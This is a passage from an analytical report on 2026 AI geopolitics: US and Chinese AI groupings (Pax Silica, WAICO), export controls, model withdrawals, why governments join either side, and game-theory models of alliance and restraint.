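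WAICO's aim is harder to classify. The phrase in the table comes from *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and describes the development of AI as a whole, not any particular system. RCC summarises one objective as promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions", which sounds more like a standard for products. The agreement's other promises are clearer. Its call for an open and non-discriminatory environment concerns access, and WAICO's coordination of rules could make regulation more consistent among its members.

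The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia, combines several meanings of safe AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates two texts from the SCO's summit in Tianjin. In one, the leaders of nine countries promised to develop "safe and responsible AI" based on respect for national sovereignty. India, an SCO member, is not among the nine. In the other, members declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, but the declaration does not oblige anyone to provide access.

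"Controllability" in the second text is ambiguous. An engineer would take it to mean that people can stop or correct the system. In Chinese industrial policy, "controllable" technology is often technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. The members may have meant only the engineering sense, since they listed the word next to reliability and transparency. Still, under this wording, a government can count replacing an American supplier as progress on AI safety.

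Vague wording helps diplomats because governments can agree to the same phrase for different reasons. China can support "safer and more predictable AI" to seek protection from foreign interference, and Kenya can support it to seek reliable software. The governments disagree again when somebody has to decide whether to switch off a model.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two American models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, so safety here meant preventing misuse.

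When a provider switches off a hosted model, its customers must move to another one or stop the service that relies on it. A Japanese hospital, for example, might use a hosted model to summarise patients' records. Its engineers have written instructions for that model and checked which mistakes it typically makes. A replacement may make different mistakes, so the hospital must either repeat the checks or use the new model without them. Switching off a model to prevent misuse could therefore make an ordinary system like the hospital's more likely to fail.

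The models were still unavailable when governments at the second Pax Silica summit signed a statement in which they looked forward to wider access to computing power and innovation in "trusted AI models". The National's coverage of the summit mentioned Anthropic's troubles alongside the administration's "avowed commitment to deregulation".

There is a good case for acting suddenly. If officials believe that a model can help someone build a weapon, warning customers a month ahead also warns anyone planning an attack. Anthropic could restore the models later, and if the danger was as serious as the government feared, 18 days of disruption was minor compared with an attack that nobody could undo.

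But a shutdown can follow a predictable procedure even when nobody can predict when it will happen. When aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines had no time to prepare, but they knew which agencies could ground an aircraft and that the regulators would publish conditions for flying it again. In June, by contrast, foreign users of American AI could not look up what level of danger would lead to a withdrawal, how long it might last or what would end it.

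Washington has done little since then to fill this gap. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers it a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Testing before release could spare customers another sudden withdrawal, because officials could raise concerns before anyone depended on the model. Foreign buyers cannot judge how likely that is while the terms are secret.

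### China's October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse, and that the commerce ministry promised most AI technology could still be exported freely. The effect on foreign customers would depend on how they use the technology.

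| How the customer gets the model | American action, June to July | Chinese draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Lost two Anthropic models for 18 days | Not covered |
| By running a copy whose weights are already public | No effect, since Anthropic keeps its weights private | Exempt |
| By having a supplier deploy a restricted model abroad | Not the main issue | Covered by the controls |
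| By waiting for a new open-source release | No effect | Simplified licensing for open-source exports |

The exemption for public technology protects many users. ChinaTechNews, citing Hugging Face, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months. China could not recall those copies, so the controls can do little about the misuse of older models.

The exemption for websites and programming interfaces is generous for most users, but it favours the kind of access that is easiest to cut off later, because the model stays on the provider's servers. A bank or ministry that wants to run a restricted model in its own data centre, where it would have more control, would face the export controls. China presents these controls partly as a safeguard against misuse, but they would make digital sovereignty harder for such customers to achieve.

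China gave more notice than the United States had in June by publishing a draft, which let foreign buyers see which technologies were listed and plan around the list. But according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must already register exports of those technologies in advance, until the final list applies. Buyers of Chinese rare earths have reason to fear licensing systems, which can cause delays for years. The American shutdown was harsher but ended in less than three weeks.

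The proposal is also in some tension with China's earlier language. *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) called AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", though a government can believe this and still restrict a few dangerous technologies, as countries do with some medical research on viruses. The safety explanation will be convincing if the final list covers mainly tools for cyberattacks or weapons, but if it covers mainly commercially valuable methods, protecting Chinese industry will be the more likely reason.

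### Do any of the texts contain a measurable safety duty?

A duty is measurable if an outsider can tell whether a government or company has met it. It needs to specify who must act, what they must do, and by when or above what level of risk. The texts in the first table contain no such duty on AI safety.

The June statement mentions testing as something that regulation should leave companies free to do. The San Francisco signatories proposed a working group on security and resilience, which might eventually agree on common tests. None of the WAICO provisions that Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, report an accident or admit an inspector. WAICO's Council could create a body to work on these questions, but the agreement does not require it to.

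The New Delhi signatories endorsed voluntary measures, and the 2024 UN resolution encourages governments to promote testing before deployment and ways to report flaws. This encouragement is useful to a ministry that wants to write a testing law, but it doesn't commit any government to act.

SCO members promised to "continuously enhance" the safety of AI. The promise sets no baseline or target, so almost any improvement would satisfy it. Members also referred to a roadmap for AI cooperation dated 12 June 2025, which is more likely to contain specific tasks than a leaders' declaration is.

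The Paris Declaration goes much further. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use. The participants agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Outsiders can check whether that repository exists and which companies have contributed to it.

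The promises on incidents and outside checks are weaker. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and they will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Independent evaluators may examine models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room for a company to refuse. Companies must follow only the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a company whose government has none has little to comply with. The declaration does not provide for deadlines, penalties or international inspectors.

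The list of signatories also limits what Paris can achieve. No Chinese company signed, so the commitments do not cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Google and Meta did not sign either. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI can publish test results without waiting for the US government to join. But warnings between governments are harder to arrange without the United States, because American officials would often be among the first to hear about an incident at one of these companies, and the declaration does not commit them to tell anyone.

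## Why do other governments join, and can they join both sides?

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires a government to do much about AI safety, so most governments probably joined for other reasons. Officials usually talk about investment and partnership when they sign. Worries about chip supplies or a powerful neighbour may matter as much, but governments seldom mention them in press releases. By early December 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both, and American officials had drafted a letter warning their partners not to join both.

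### Five motives and how to recognise them

A government's actions before and after it signs are better evidence of its motives than its announcement.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips and models | The government had trouble getting export licences and asks for easier ones after joining | It could already buy what it wanted |
| Investment | Companies sign contracts and start building after it joins | It had already secured the projects |
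| Security ties | It depends on one power's armed forces, or gives up cheaper equipment to please that power | It keeps buying sensitive equipment from the other power |
| Status and a voice in rules | It offers to host meetings, seeks posts and proposes texts | It sends junior officials who propose nothing |
| Insurance against either power | It keeps suppliers from both countries and runs some models on its own servers | It drops one supplier of its own accord |

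Governments can get some of the benefits associated with membership without joining. China offers training to developing countries in general, and anyone can download its open-weight models, so neither fully explains why a government would sign in Shanghai. Washington negotiates its largest chip deals with one government at a time, so those deals do not fully explain why a government would sign on to Pax Silica either. Membership adds a place in the group's discussions and shows goodwill, which may help in the bilateral talks where governments get most of what they want.

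The six cases below differ in how openly the government has explained itself.

| Government | Joined | Official reason | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pax Silica | A share in the growth of the AI economy | Chip access |
| United Arab Emirates | Pax Silica | Investment and a long partnership with the United States | Chip access, then security |
| European Union | Pax Silica | Secure supply chains and new business | Insurance against China's mineral controls |
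| Indonesia | WAICO | Not well documented | Insurance |
| Brazil | WAICO | Not well documented | A voice in rules |
| Kazakhstan | Both | Investment and technology transfer | Chip access from one side, status and insurance from the other |

### India

India was absent from Pax Silica's launch in December 2025, and some commentators worried that it had missed a chance to influence chip supply chains. It signed two months later, on the last day of its own AI summit. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) gives several reasons, and access to chips seems the most important. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put India in a middle tier of countries that needed licences for advanced processors, and India still relies on Nvidia and Google for its computing power. The Pax Silica founders promised to try to give trusted partners access to the whole AI stack.

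So far India has gained early membership but no guaranteed supply. In November it and nine other countries agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

The main risk for governments that adopt US technology is that Washington could later withdraw it. In March, Bhandari urged Washington to assure its partners that it would not do so arbitrarily. Three months later, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

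Bhandari expects India to keep hedging by maintaining ties with both rivals to limit its dependence on either. India has kept Huawei out of much of its telephone network, but it did so for its own reasons and would probably treat Chinese AI suppliers the same way. Indian companies may still prefer cheap Chinese hardware. American export controls don't ban them from buying it, but they have made it harder to get by leaving Chinese manufacturers so short of chips that they serve customers at home first and give up markets such as India.

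India has not joined WAICO. A deadly border clash with Chinese troops in 2020 and years of tension since are enough to explain why. But India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, two of the six groupings with which China has promised AI cooperation centres, so it could still accept some Chinese help.

### The United Arab Emirates

*UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) quotes Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who led the UAE delegation, on investment, shared projects and more than 50 years of partnership with the United States. The delegation also included G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the AI investor MGX.

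The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a member getting what it wanted. It joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and in July Washington moved it into a more favoured group for export licensing. Membership may not have caused this, because the two governments had agreed on a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, months before Pax Silica existed. The country's main AI company, G42, had also chosen American technology over Chinese before the country joined. It promised in late 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April.

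American officials have long feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up serving China. In February 2026 G42 responded by proposing a system that would continuously show where American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the system would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, and that G42 presented it as a model for other members. A foreign power could then follow much of what happened in the host country's data centres, which would be a major concession for a government concerned about digital sovereignty. Abu Dhabi's willingness to accept this suggests that it wants the chips very much.

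Security probably matters too. The Emirates host American forces, and on 15 November 2026 they signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Two days later, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned a renewed Iranian attack on neighbouring Bahrain. Iran had signed the WAICO agreement in July, which can only have made that organisation less attractive to Abu Dhabi.

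Bahrain itself has gone less far. It signed the June statement on AI Opportunity but has not joined Pax Silica.

### The European Union

The European Commission expected joining to bring secure supplies and new business, and also to contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". It signed soon after adopting a package of laws on that subject, including a second Chips Act to make semiconductor supplies more resilient.

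Joining an American group such as Pax Silica to protect sovereignty makes sense if the danger is China's control of minerals. China's rare earth controls affected European manufacturers in 2025, and a group that finances refineries outside China would help them. Joining makes less sense if the danger is dependence on American chips, cloud services and models, because Pax Silica would not reduce that dependence and might increase it.

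The Commission also had a reason to join that its announcement does not mention. Finland, Sweden, Greece, Germany and the Netherlands were joining Pax Silica by June, and Italy followed. The EU sets trade policy for its member states, but if the Commission had stayed out, several of them would have discussed trade with Washington without it. By joining, it could at least try to keep those countries to a common position.

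The EU has gained little else visible. It won a footnote on terminology in the San Francisco text but did not sign in time for the ceremony. It risks gradually losing regulatory freedom, since American officials can now cite its signature when they object to a European rule. But the same episode suggests that the risk is manageable, because European governments disliked the definitions, delayed signing, and suffered no known penalty.

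### Indonesia

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia among five examples of countries that signed on the first day. China had reason to mention Indonesia, since it has the world's fourth-largest population and a long tradition of avoiding alliances, which its diplomats call a "free and active" foreign policy.

That tradition is probably the best guide to Indonesia's motives. Indonesia tries to do business with everyone, and it joined BRICS in January 2025 while applying to join the OECD. It mines more than half of the world's nickel, a battery metal, but Chinese companies own most of its nickel refineries. A vote in WAICO has few drawbacks for Jakarta and pleases China, the largest investor in its nickel industry. It also leaves open a deal with the United States, for which nickel would be useful.

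Since November 2026, American exporters have needed licences to sell chips to five countries, which are Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Thailand and Singapore. The list fits Washington's stated worry about chips being passed on to China much better than it fits a wish to punish countries for signing the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed that agreement, but Thailand has joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica, and Singapore was among the first members of Pax Silica.

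Indonesia therefore faces a risk, but leaving WAICO would not remove it. To get chips more easily, the government would have to convince American officials that the country's data centres do not secretly serve Chinese customers, perhaps with the kind of tracking G42 has offered.

### Brazil

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Latin American countries among WAICO's signatories, alongside Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brazil has by far the largest economy of the Latin American signatories. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama chose Pax Silica instead.

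Brazil's record is consistent with wanting influence over the rules. It hosted the BRICS summit in July 2025, where leaders adopted a statement calling for AI governance centred on the UN. WAICO gives each member a vote and promises to support the UN's work, while Pax Silica offers no votes. Brazil also had a recent reason to want protection against US pressure. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly in protest at the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. China has been Brazil's largest trading partner since 2009.

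A vote in an organisation that is not yet operating has little value. Brazil hopes to attract large foreign data centres, so it could lose more than Lesotho or Laos would if American firms came to see it as aligned with China. But Brazil also has some of the world's largest rare earth deposits, which give Washington a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Brazil's behaviour in the WAICO Council could confirm or refute this account. Brazil is likely to propose texts and sometimes vote against China if it wants a say in decisions, but will probably do neither if it mainly wants Chinese trade and investment.

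### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. When it joined Pax Silica, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, spoke of investment, technology transfer and moving beyond "the role of a raw materials supplier", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Oil makes up about half of the country's exports.

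These plans depend most on American technology. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a group of data centres in the city of Ekibastuz. The plan is for 100,000 graphics processors and $10 billion of investment. Construction has begun, but the minister expects to open only 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

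China offers smaller projects but more prominence. RUSI reports that Kazakhstan's President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph at the Shanghai conference in July and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. Such honours are rare for a country of 20 million people at an event on advanced technology. Tokayev began his speech in Mandarin, and he has offered to host WAICO's first meeting.

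Kazakhstan has sought good relations with every major power since independence, a policy it calls "multi-vector". Kukeyeva argues in *From Balancing to Active Hedging* that the policy became more active after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In this account, Kazakhstan limits its exposure to any one power and uses its seats in multilateral forums to gain economically and politically, with separate tracks for Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf. Joining two AI groupings within three weeks fits that policy.

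Kazakhstan also has uranium to bargain with. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), it mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, more than any country except Canada. Nuclear power is one of the few steady sources of electricity for large data centres, so the United States would have trouble treating Kazakhstan as dispensable.

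### The draft letter of August 2026

Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. A repost of the story, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), quotes the letter's main warning: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft calls a Pax Silica signature a commitment, urges governments to "choose deliberately", and says members cannot combine that commitment with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

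The letter's wording leaves room for argument. At least ten of the 35 addressees had never signed the Pax Silica declaration, so for them the letter could only be advice about joining later. The drafters objected only to initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and have conflicting expectations. Since WAICO does not require members to refuse American technology, Kazakhstan could reply that its two memberships don't conflict.

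The Pax Silica declaration has no procedure for expelling a member. To exclude a country, Washington would probably stop inviting it to meetings and leave it out of joint investments, which Reuters describes as the main benefit of membership.

The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington opposed politicising trade and technology, and said that such actions would "stifle global AI advances". In blunter comments in Chinese state media, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market (Qi and Yin, 2026, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*). China did not respond by asking WAICO's members to leave Pax Silica. It had no need to, since it gains from countries belonging to both as long as the United States has more to withhold.

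Kazakhstan's embassy did not answer Reuters, and Kazakh officials said nothing in public about the double membership. But four days after the report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). The two countries are also developing AI models for managing water. These projects may have been planned long before the leak, so they are better evidence that Kazakhstan stayed on course than that it meant to defy Washington. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told Haidar that the country was unlikely to give up cooperation with China on AI, and that much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go (*Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, 2026).

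Uzbekistan has joined WAICO but also wants closer ties with American companies. On 24 August, presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev said that American firms had the most advanced chips and models, while China's open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both".

American officials meanwhile treated Kazakhstan as a valued partner. Six members of the US House from both parties met Tokayev in Astana on 25 August (The Times of Central Asia, *Bipartisan U.S. Congressional Visit Highlights Expanding Partnership with Kazakhstan*, 2026). In September the US consul general told Kemelova that relations had "never been stronger" (*‘Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,’ US Consul General Says*, 2026).

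By early December, there was no public sign that the State Department had sent the letter or dropped it. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates the draft to June, but Reuters found no date on it, and June is when the addressees signed the statement. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither was any government that joined Pax Silica after February, so its absence does not show that Washington had begun to exclude it.

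The leak may still have discouraged others. ChinaTechNews reported on 19 August that WAICO had grown from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month, and it still had 38 in early November. But Pax Silica also stayed at 25 between August and late October. The most eager governments had probably joined both groupings already, and others may have been waiting to see whether WAICO would start work.

### Who belongs to both?

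Government of Kazakhstan adds Norway and the Philippines to the known members of Pax Silica, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names the countries that joined at the June summit. The State Department welcomed Italy in July. Together with the earlier signatories, this makes 23 countries and the EU, one short of the official total of 25:

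- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- The Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates
- Europe: Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the EU
- The Americas: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and the United States

Of the Pax Silica signatories listed above, only Kazakhstan is also among the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC lists. The list above omits one Pax Silica signatory, but RUSI confirmed on 22 October that none of the 24 signatories other than Kazakhstan had joined WAICO.

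| Combination | Known overlap |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration and WAICO | Kazakhstan |
| AI Opportunity statement and WAICO | Kazakhstan; reports on the draft letter name no other |
| San Francisco Declaration and WAICO | None |
| Pax Silica declaration and BRICS | India, United Arab Emirates |

Few governments belong to both groupings, but more than half of the UN's 193 members belong to neither, including Canada, Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Türkiye. Many governments that chose one grouping also still do business with the other side. For example, South Korea sells memory chips to China, and Malaysia hosts American data centres.

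### When does a threat to expel members work?

A simple example shows what Washington's warning can and cannot do. Suppose a country values membership of group A at 5 and membership of group B at 4. If A tolerates double membership, joining both is worth 9. Now suppose that A expels double members with probability *q*. The country keeps 9 if A leaves it alone and only 4 if A expels it, so on average it gets

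9(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 9 − 5*q*.

Joining A alone gives it 5. Joining both is better when 9 − 5*q* is greater than 5, so when *q* is below 0.8. If B is worth only 1, joining both yields 6 − 5*q*, and the threshold falls to 0.2. In general, the threshold is the value of B divided by the value of A.

| Value of A | Value of B | Join both if the chance of expulsion is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80 percent |
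| 5 | 1 | 20 percent |
| 10 | 4 | 40 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 10 percent |

A weak threat of expulsion is enough to deter countries that would gain little from joining WAICO, such as Japan and Germany. But these two had shown no sign of wanting to join, so the threat works best on the countries Washington least needs to deter. A country that values both groups highly will join both unless it thinks expulsion is almost certain. The threat is unlikely to convince it, because the draft was never sent and the group it concerns has no expulsion procedure.

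Washington could also offer more. Doubling the value of A from 5 to 10 halves the threshold, and a better offer benefits a country without causing the resentment that a threat does. For Kazakhstan, a reliable supply of licensed chips would probably be worth more than a place at Pax Silica meetings.

China can raise the value of B only with benefits it reserves for members, and most of what it has promised is also open to outsiders. This suggests that WAICO membership is worth little to Kazakhstan and that even a modest threat should have persuaded it to leave. Kazakhstan may have stayed because it thinks expulsion is unlikely, or because leaving would offend China, its neighbour.

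The example leaves out that second possibility because it treats the country as choosing for the first time. Suppose Kazakhstan is already in both groups, and leaving B would damage its relations with China, a loss of 2. Staying only in A would be worth 5 − 2 = 3. If it stayed in both and was certain to be expelled from A, it would still have B, worth 4, so it should stay in both even if Washington threatens expulsion. The American letter would have been more effective before 16 July than after.

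The calculation also assumes that A either expels a member or does nothing, and that A loses nothing by expelling it. Washington could instead delay licences or leave a country out of one project. If the country lost 2 rather than 5 as a result, joining both would still yield at least 7, so a milder penalty would be easier to carry out but could not change the country's choice. A is also less likely to expel a member if it would lose uranium or gallium by doing so, so *q* varies by country and is higher for Costa Rica than for Kazakhstan.

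The values are uncertain and can change. The United States withdrew two of its models in June, and by August China was considering limits on foreign access to its best ones. A government that expects either supplier to fail it at some point has a reason to keep both, and a simple average does not capture that reason.

### Can "swing states" broker between the powers?

Some analysts think that countries with ties to both sides could shape the international order as well as protect themselves. They call these countries "swing states", after the American states that decide close elections. In 2012 the American analysts Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine applied the term to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. On AI, the argument applies best to countries with some technical strength of their own, such as India, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates. The Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes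 a similar role for that country, as a "connector" between powers.

A government that hedges deals with the United States and China separately for its own benefit, while a broker gets them to accept something they would not have agreed to on their own, for example by hosting talks, drafting a text or running tests that both trust.

A few governments have acted as brokers between the United States and China. India produced a summit declaration in February 2026 that both powers signed. In 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. G42's chip tracking could also become a kind of brokerage. Washington wants exclusive partners partly because it cannot see where American chips go. If a third country could prove that Chinese firms were not using them, it would have a better case for keeping other ties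 with China.

Such proof might matter for the Ekibastuz data centres. With 100,000 processors, they could easily rent Chinese companies enough computing power to come under the American remote-access rule. Reliable records of who uses the processors would address Washington's concern more directly than Kazakhstan leaving WAICO would, because a Chinese company could still rent computing power there through an intermediary.

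A country can broker an agreement between the United States and China only if both see some benefit in one. The broker needs something that neither can easily replace, such as minerals, manufacturing, a large market or a reputation for competence. It also needs engineers who can judge technical proposals, and enough independence to disappoint either side. Singapore has the engineers and the reputation, while Kazakhstan has the minerals but relies heavily on foreign technology for its AI projects.

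The first objection is that Washington and Beijing don't need a broker, since they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel without outside help. A broker would be more useful if the two stopped talking, which could happen if the trade truce ends.

A broker may also weaken a text to secure agreement, as India did with its summit declaration. Other governments may have wanted a stronger text with fewer signatures.

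Most swing states also have less leverage than the argument assumes. Kazakhstan's two main language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that Meta published, and the country cannot expand its supercomputers without American licences. The United States can also bargain with each country separately. If India asks too much for its cooperation, the United States can make a better offer to the Emirates or Indonesia.

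The case for the six governments as brokers between the United States and China is therefore strongest on narrow technical questions, where a test or a record can settle a dispute. There is little evidence that any of the six has changed what either country is willing to restrict.

### Cooperation without either power

Middle powers could instead work together. A middle power here means a state other than the United States or China with real influence on AI or its supply chain, though the term has no settled definition. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that such countries must act together or accept terms set by the great powers.

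Middle powers have had some success with rules. The latest REAIM text on military AI and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security both went ahead without the United States and China. American companies signed the Paris Declaration, so middle powers can sometimes reach American developers even when the US government doesn't join.

Cooperation on technology is harder, because the technology usually includes American or Chinese products. Sherkala, a language model from the Abu Dhabi company Inception, which belongs to G42, is an example of two middle powers working together on a language that the large laboratories have neglected, but its developers built it on an American model. Europe's largest shared supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 processors from the American company Nvidia.

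Minerals give governments more independence. Eurasian Resources Group, a mining company with large operations in Kazakhstan, plans a plant that would produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, with a long-term contract to supply Japan's Mitsubishi, according to The Times of Central Asia. The deal would give Japan a source outside China and Kazakhstan a buyer outside Russia and China. Deals like this advance Pax Silica's aims without requiring a government to sign its declaration.

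Middle powers can also use the great powers' meetings to pursue their own diplomacy. At the Pax Silica summit in June, the Emirati delegation held talks with Qatar, Finland, India, Israel, South Korea, Norway, the Philippines, Costa Rica, Singapore, Britain and the EU as well as with the Americans.

These countries struggle to form a lasting coalition because they want different things. The Emirates want as many American chips as possible, the EU wants freedom to regulate, Brazil wants a larger role for the UN, and India wants its own industry. Each may also accept a good bilateral offer from Washington or Beijing, which would weaken the others' bargaining position. Rotating leadership and small secretariats make this hard to prevent.

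Joint projects with a limited purpose look more promising than a third bloc. Governments that buy AI for hospitals and tax offices could agree to require the same tests, and to require the same notice from suppliers before they withdraw a model. One government might be too small a customer to insist on these terms, but American and Chinese companies would both have reason to accept them from a large enough group.

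## How well does the rivalry explain the cooperation?

Many accounts of AI diplomacy treat Pax Silica and WAICO as two sides of one contest. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive power over its rival.
2. Neither the United States nor China controls the whole AI stack, so each seeks partners who can help it lead.
3. Cooperation on AI therefore follows the split between the two powers.

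The first premise draws on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea caught on in Washington after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close and would arrive suddenly. AGI has no agreed definition, but the term usually means AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

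The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, makes a milder version of the argument that does not depend on world domination. It sees the technology race as part of a wider disagreement over how to organise the world, with AI as one means of shaping the outcome. This version is easier to defend because it only requires AI to be useful, but it is harder to test because almost anything either government does could count as an attempt to shape world order.

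### What the explanation predicts

If cooperation follows the split, the effects should show in who joins which grouping, what the groupings work on, and when governments act.

| Area | Prediction | What happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Few governments join both groupings | Kazakhstan is the only known case | Met |
| Membership | Each power gathers as many useful partners as it can | Both recruited widely, but Washington tightened chip sales to some partners | Partly met |
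| Membership | Partners support their power in other forums | Only Paraguay voted with the United States against the UN's scientific panel | Failed |
| Agendas | Each grouping works on the sources of AI power | Pax Silica covers chips and minerals; WAICO offers little computing power | Partly met |
| Agendas | Each power refuses texts that the other supports | Both accepted five of the eight main decisions on civilian AI | Failed |
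| Timing | New groupings answer the rival's moves | Pax Silica followed China's wider rare earth controls, but WAICO had roots in 2023 | Partly met |
| Timing | Talks stop when restrictions tighten | Trump and Xi met in the week that a new chip rule took effect | Failed |

Pax Silica and WAICO share fewer members than chance would predict, but the rivalry may not be the reason. Apart from the United States and China, Pax Silica has 22 known member countries and WAICO has 36 known signatories, out of 191 other UN members. If joining one had nothing to do with joining the other, about four countries would be in both (22 × 36 ÷ 191 ≈ 4.1), but only one is. A division between richer and poorer countries would produce much the same pattern, since 15 of Pax Silica's 23 known members, counting the United States, belong to the OECD and none of the known WAICO signatories does.

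The second premise doesn't fit well with how the United States treats its partners. According to R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, American strategy also depended on other countries building on American AI, but the AI Diffusion Rule angered many of the allies whose business it needed. A government that wants partners but doesn't trust them with its best technology will court and restrict them at the same time, as the United States has done with Singapore.

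China proposed WAICO three days after the United States released its AI Action Plan. That is too little time to design a treaty organisation, so the timing is weak evidence that the plan prompted the proposal. Pax Silica is a better example of cooperation prompted by the rivalry, because its declaration about unreliable suppliers came two months after China widened its rare earth controls.

Defenders of the rivalry explanation can reply that the shared texts required neither power to give anything up, and that both would have refused real limits on their companies or armies. Both declined the latest REAIM text on military AI, which supports this reply. But this argument would show that rivalry limits what the two powers will agree to, whereas the original conclusion was that rivalry determines whom they cooperate with.

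### When rivals can restrain themselves

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show where such a limit comes from. Suppose two powers each choose whether to restrain their development of a dangerous kind of AI or to race. Higher numbers mean outcomes that a power prefers.

| Outcome for one power | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game with early detection |
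|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

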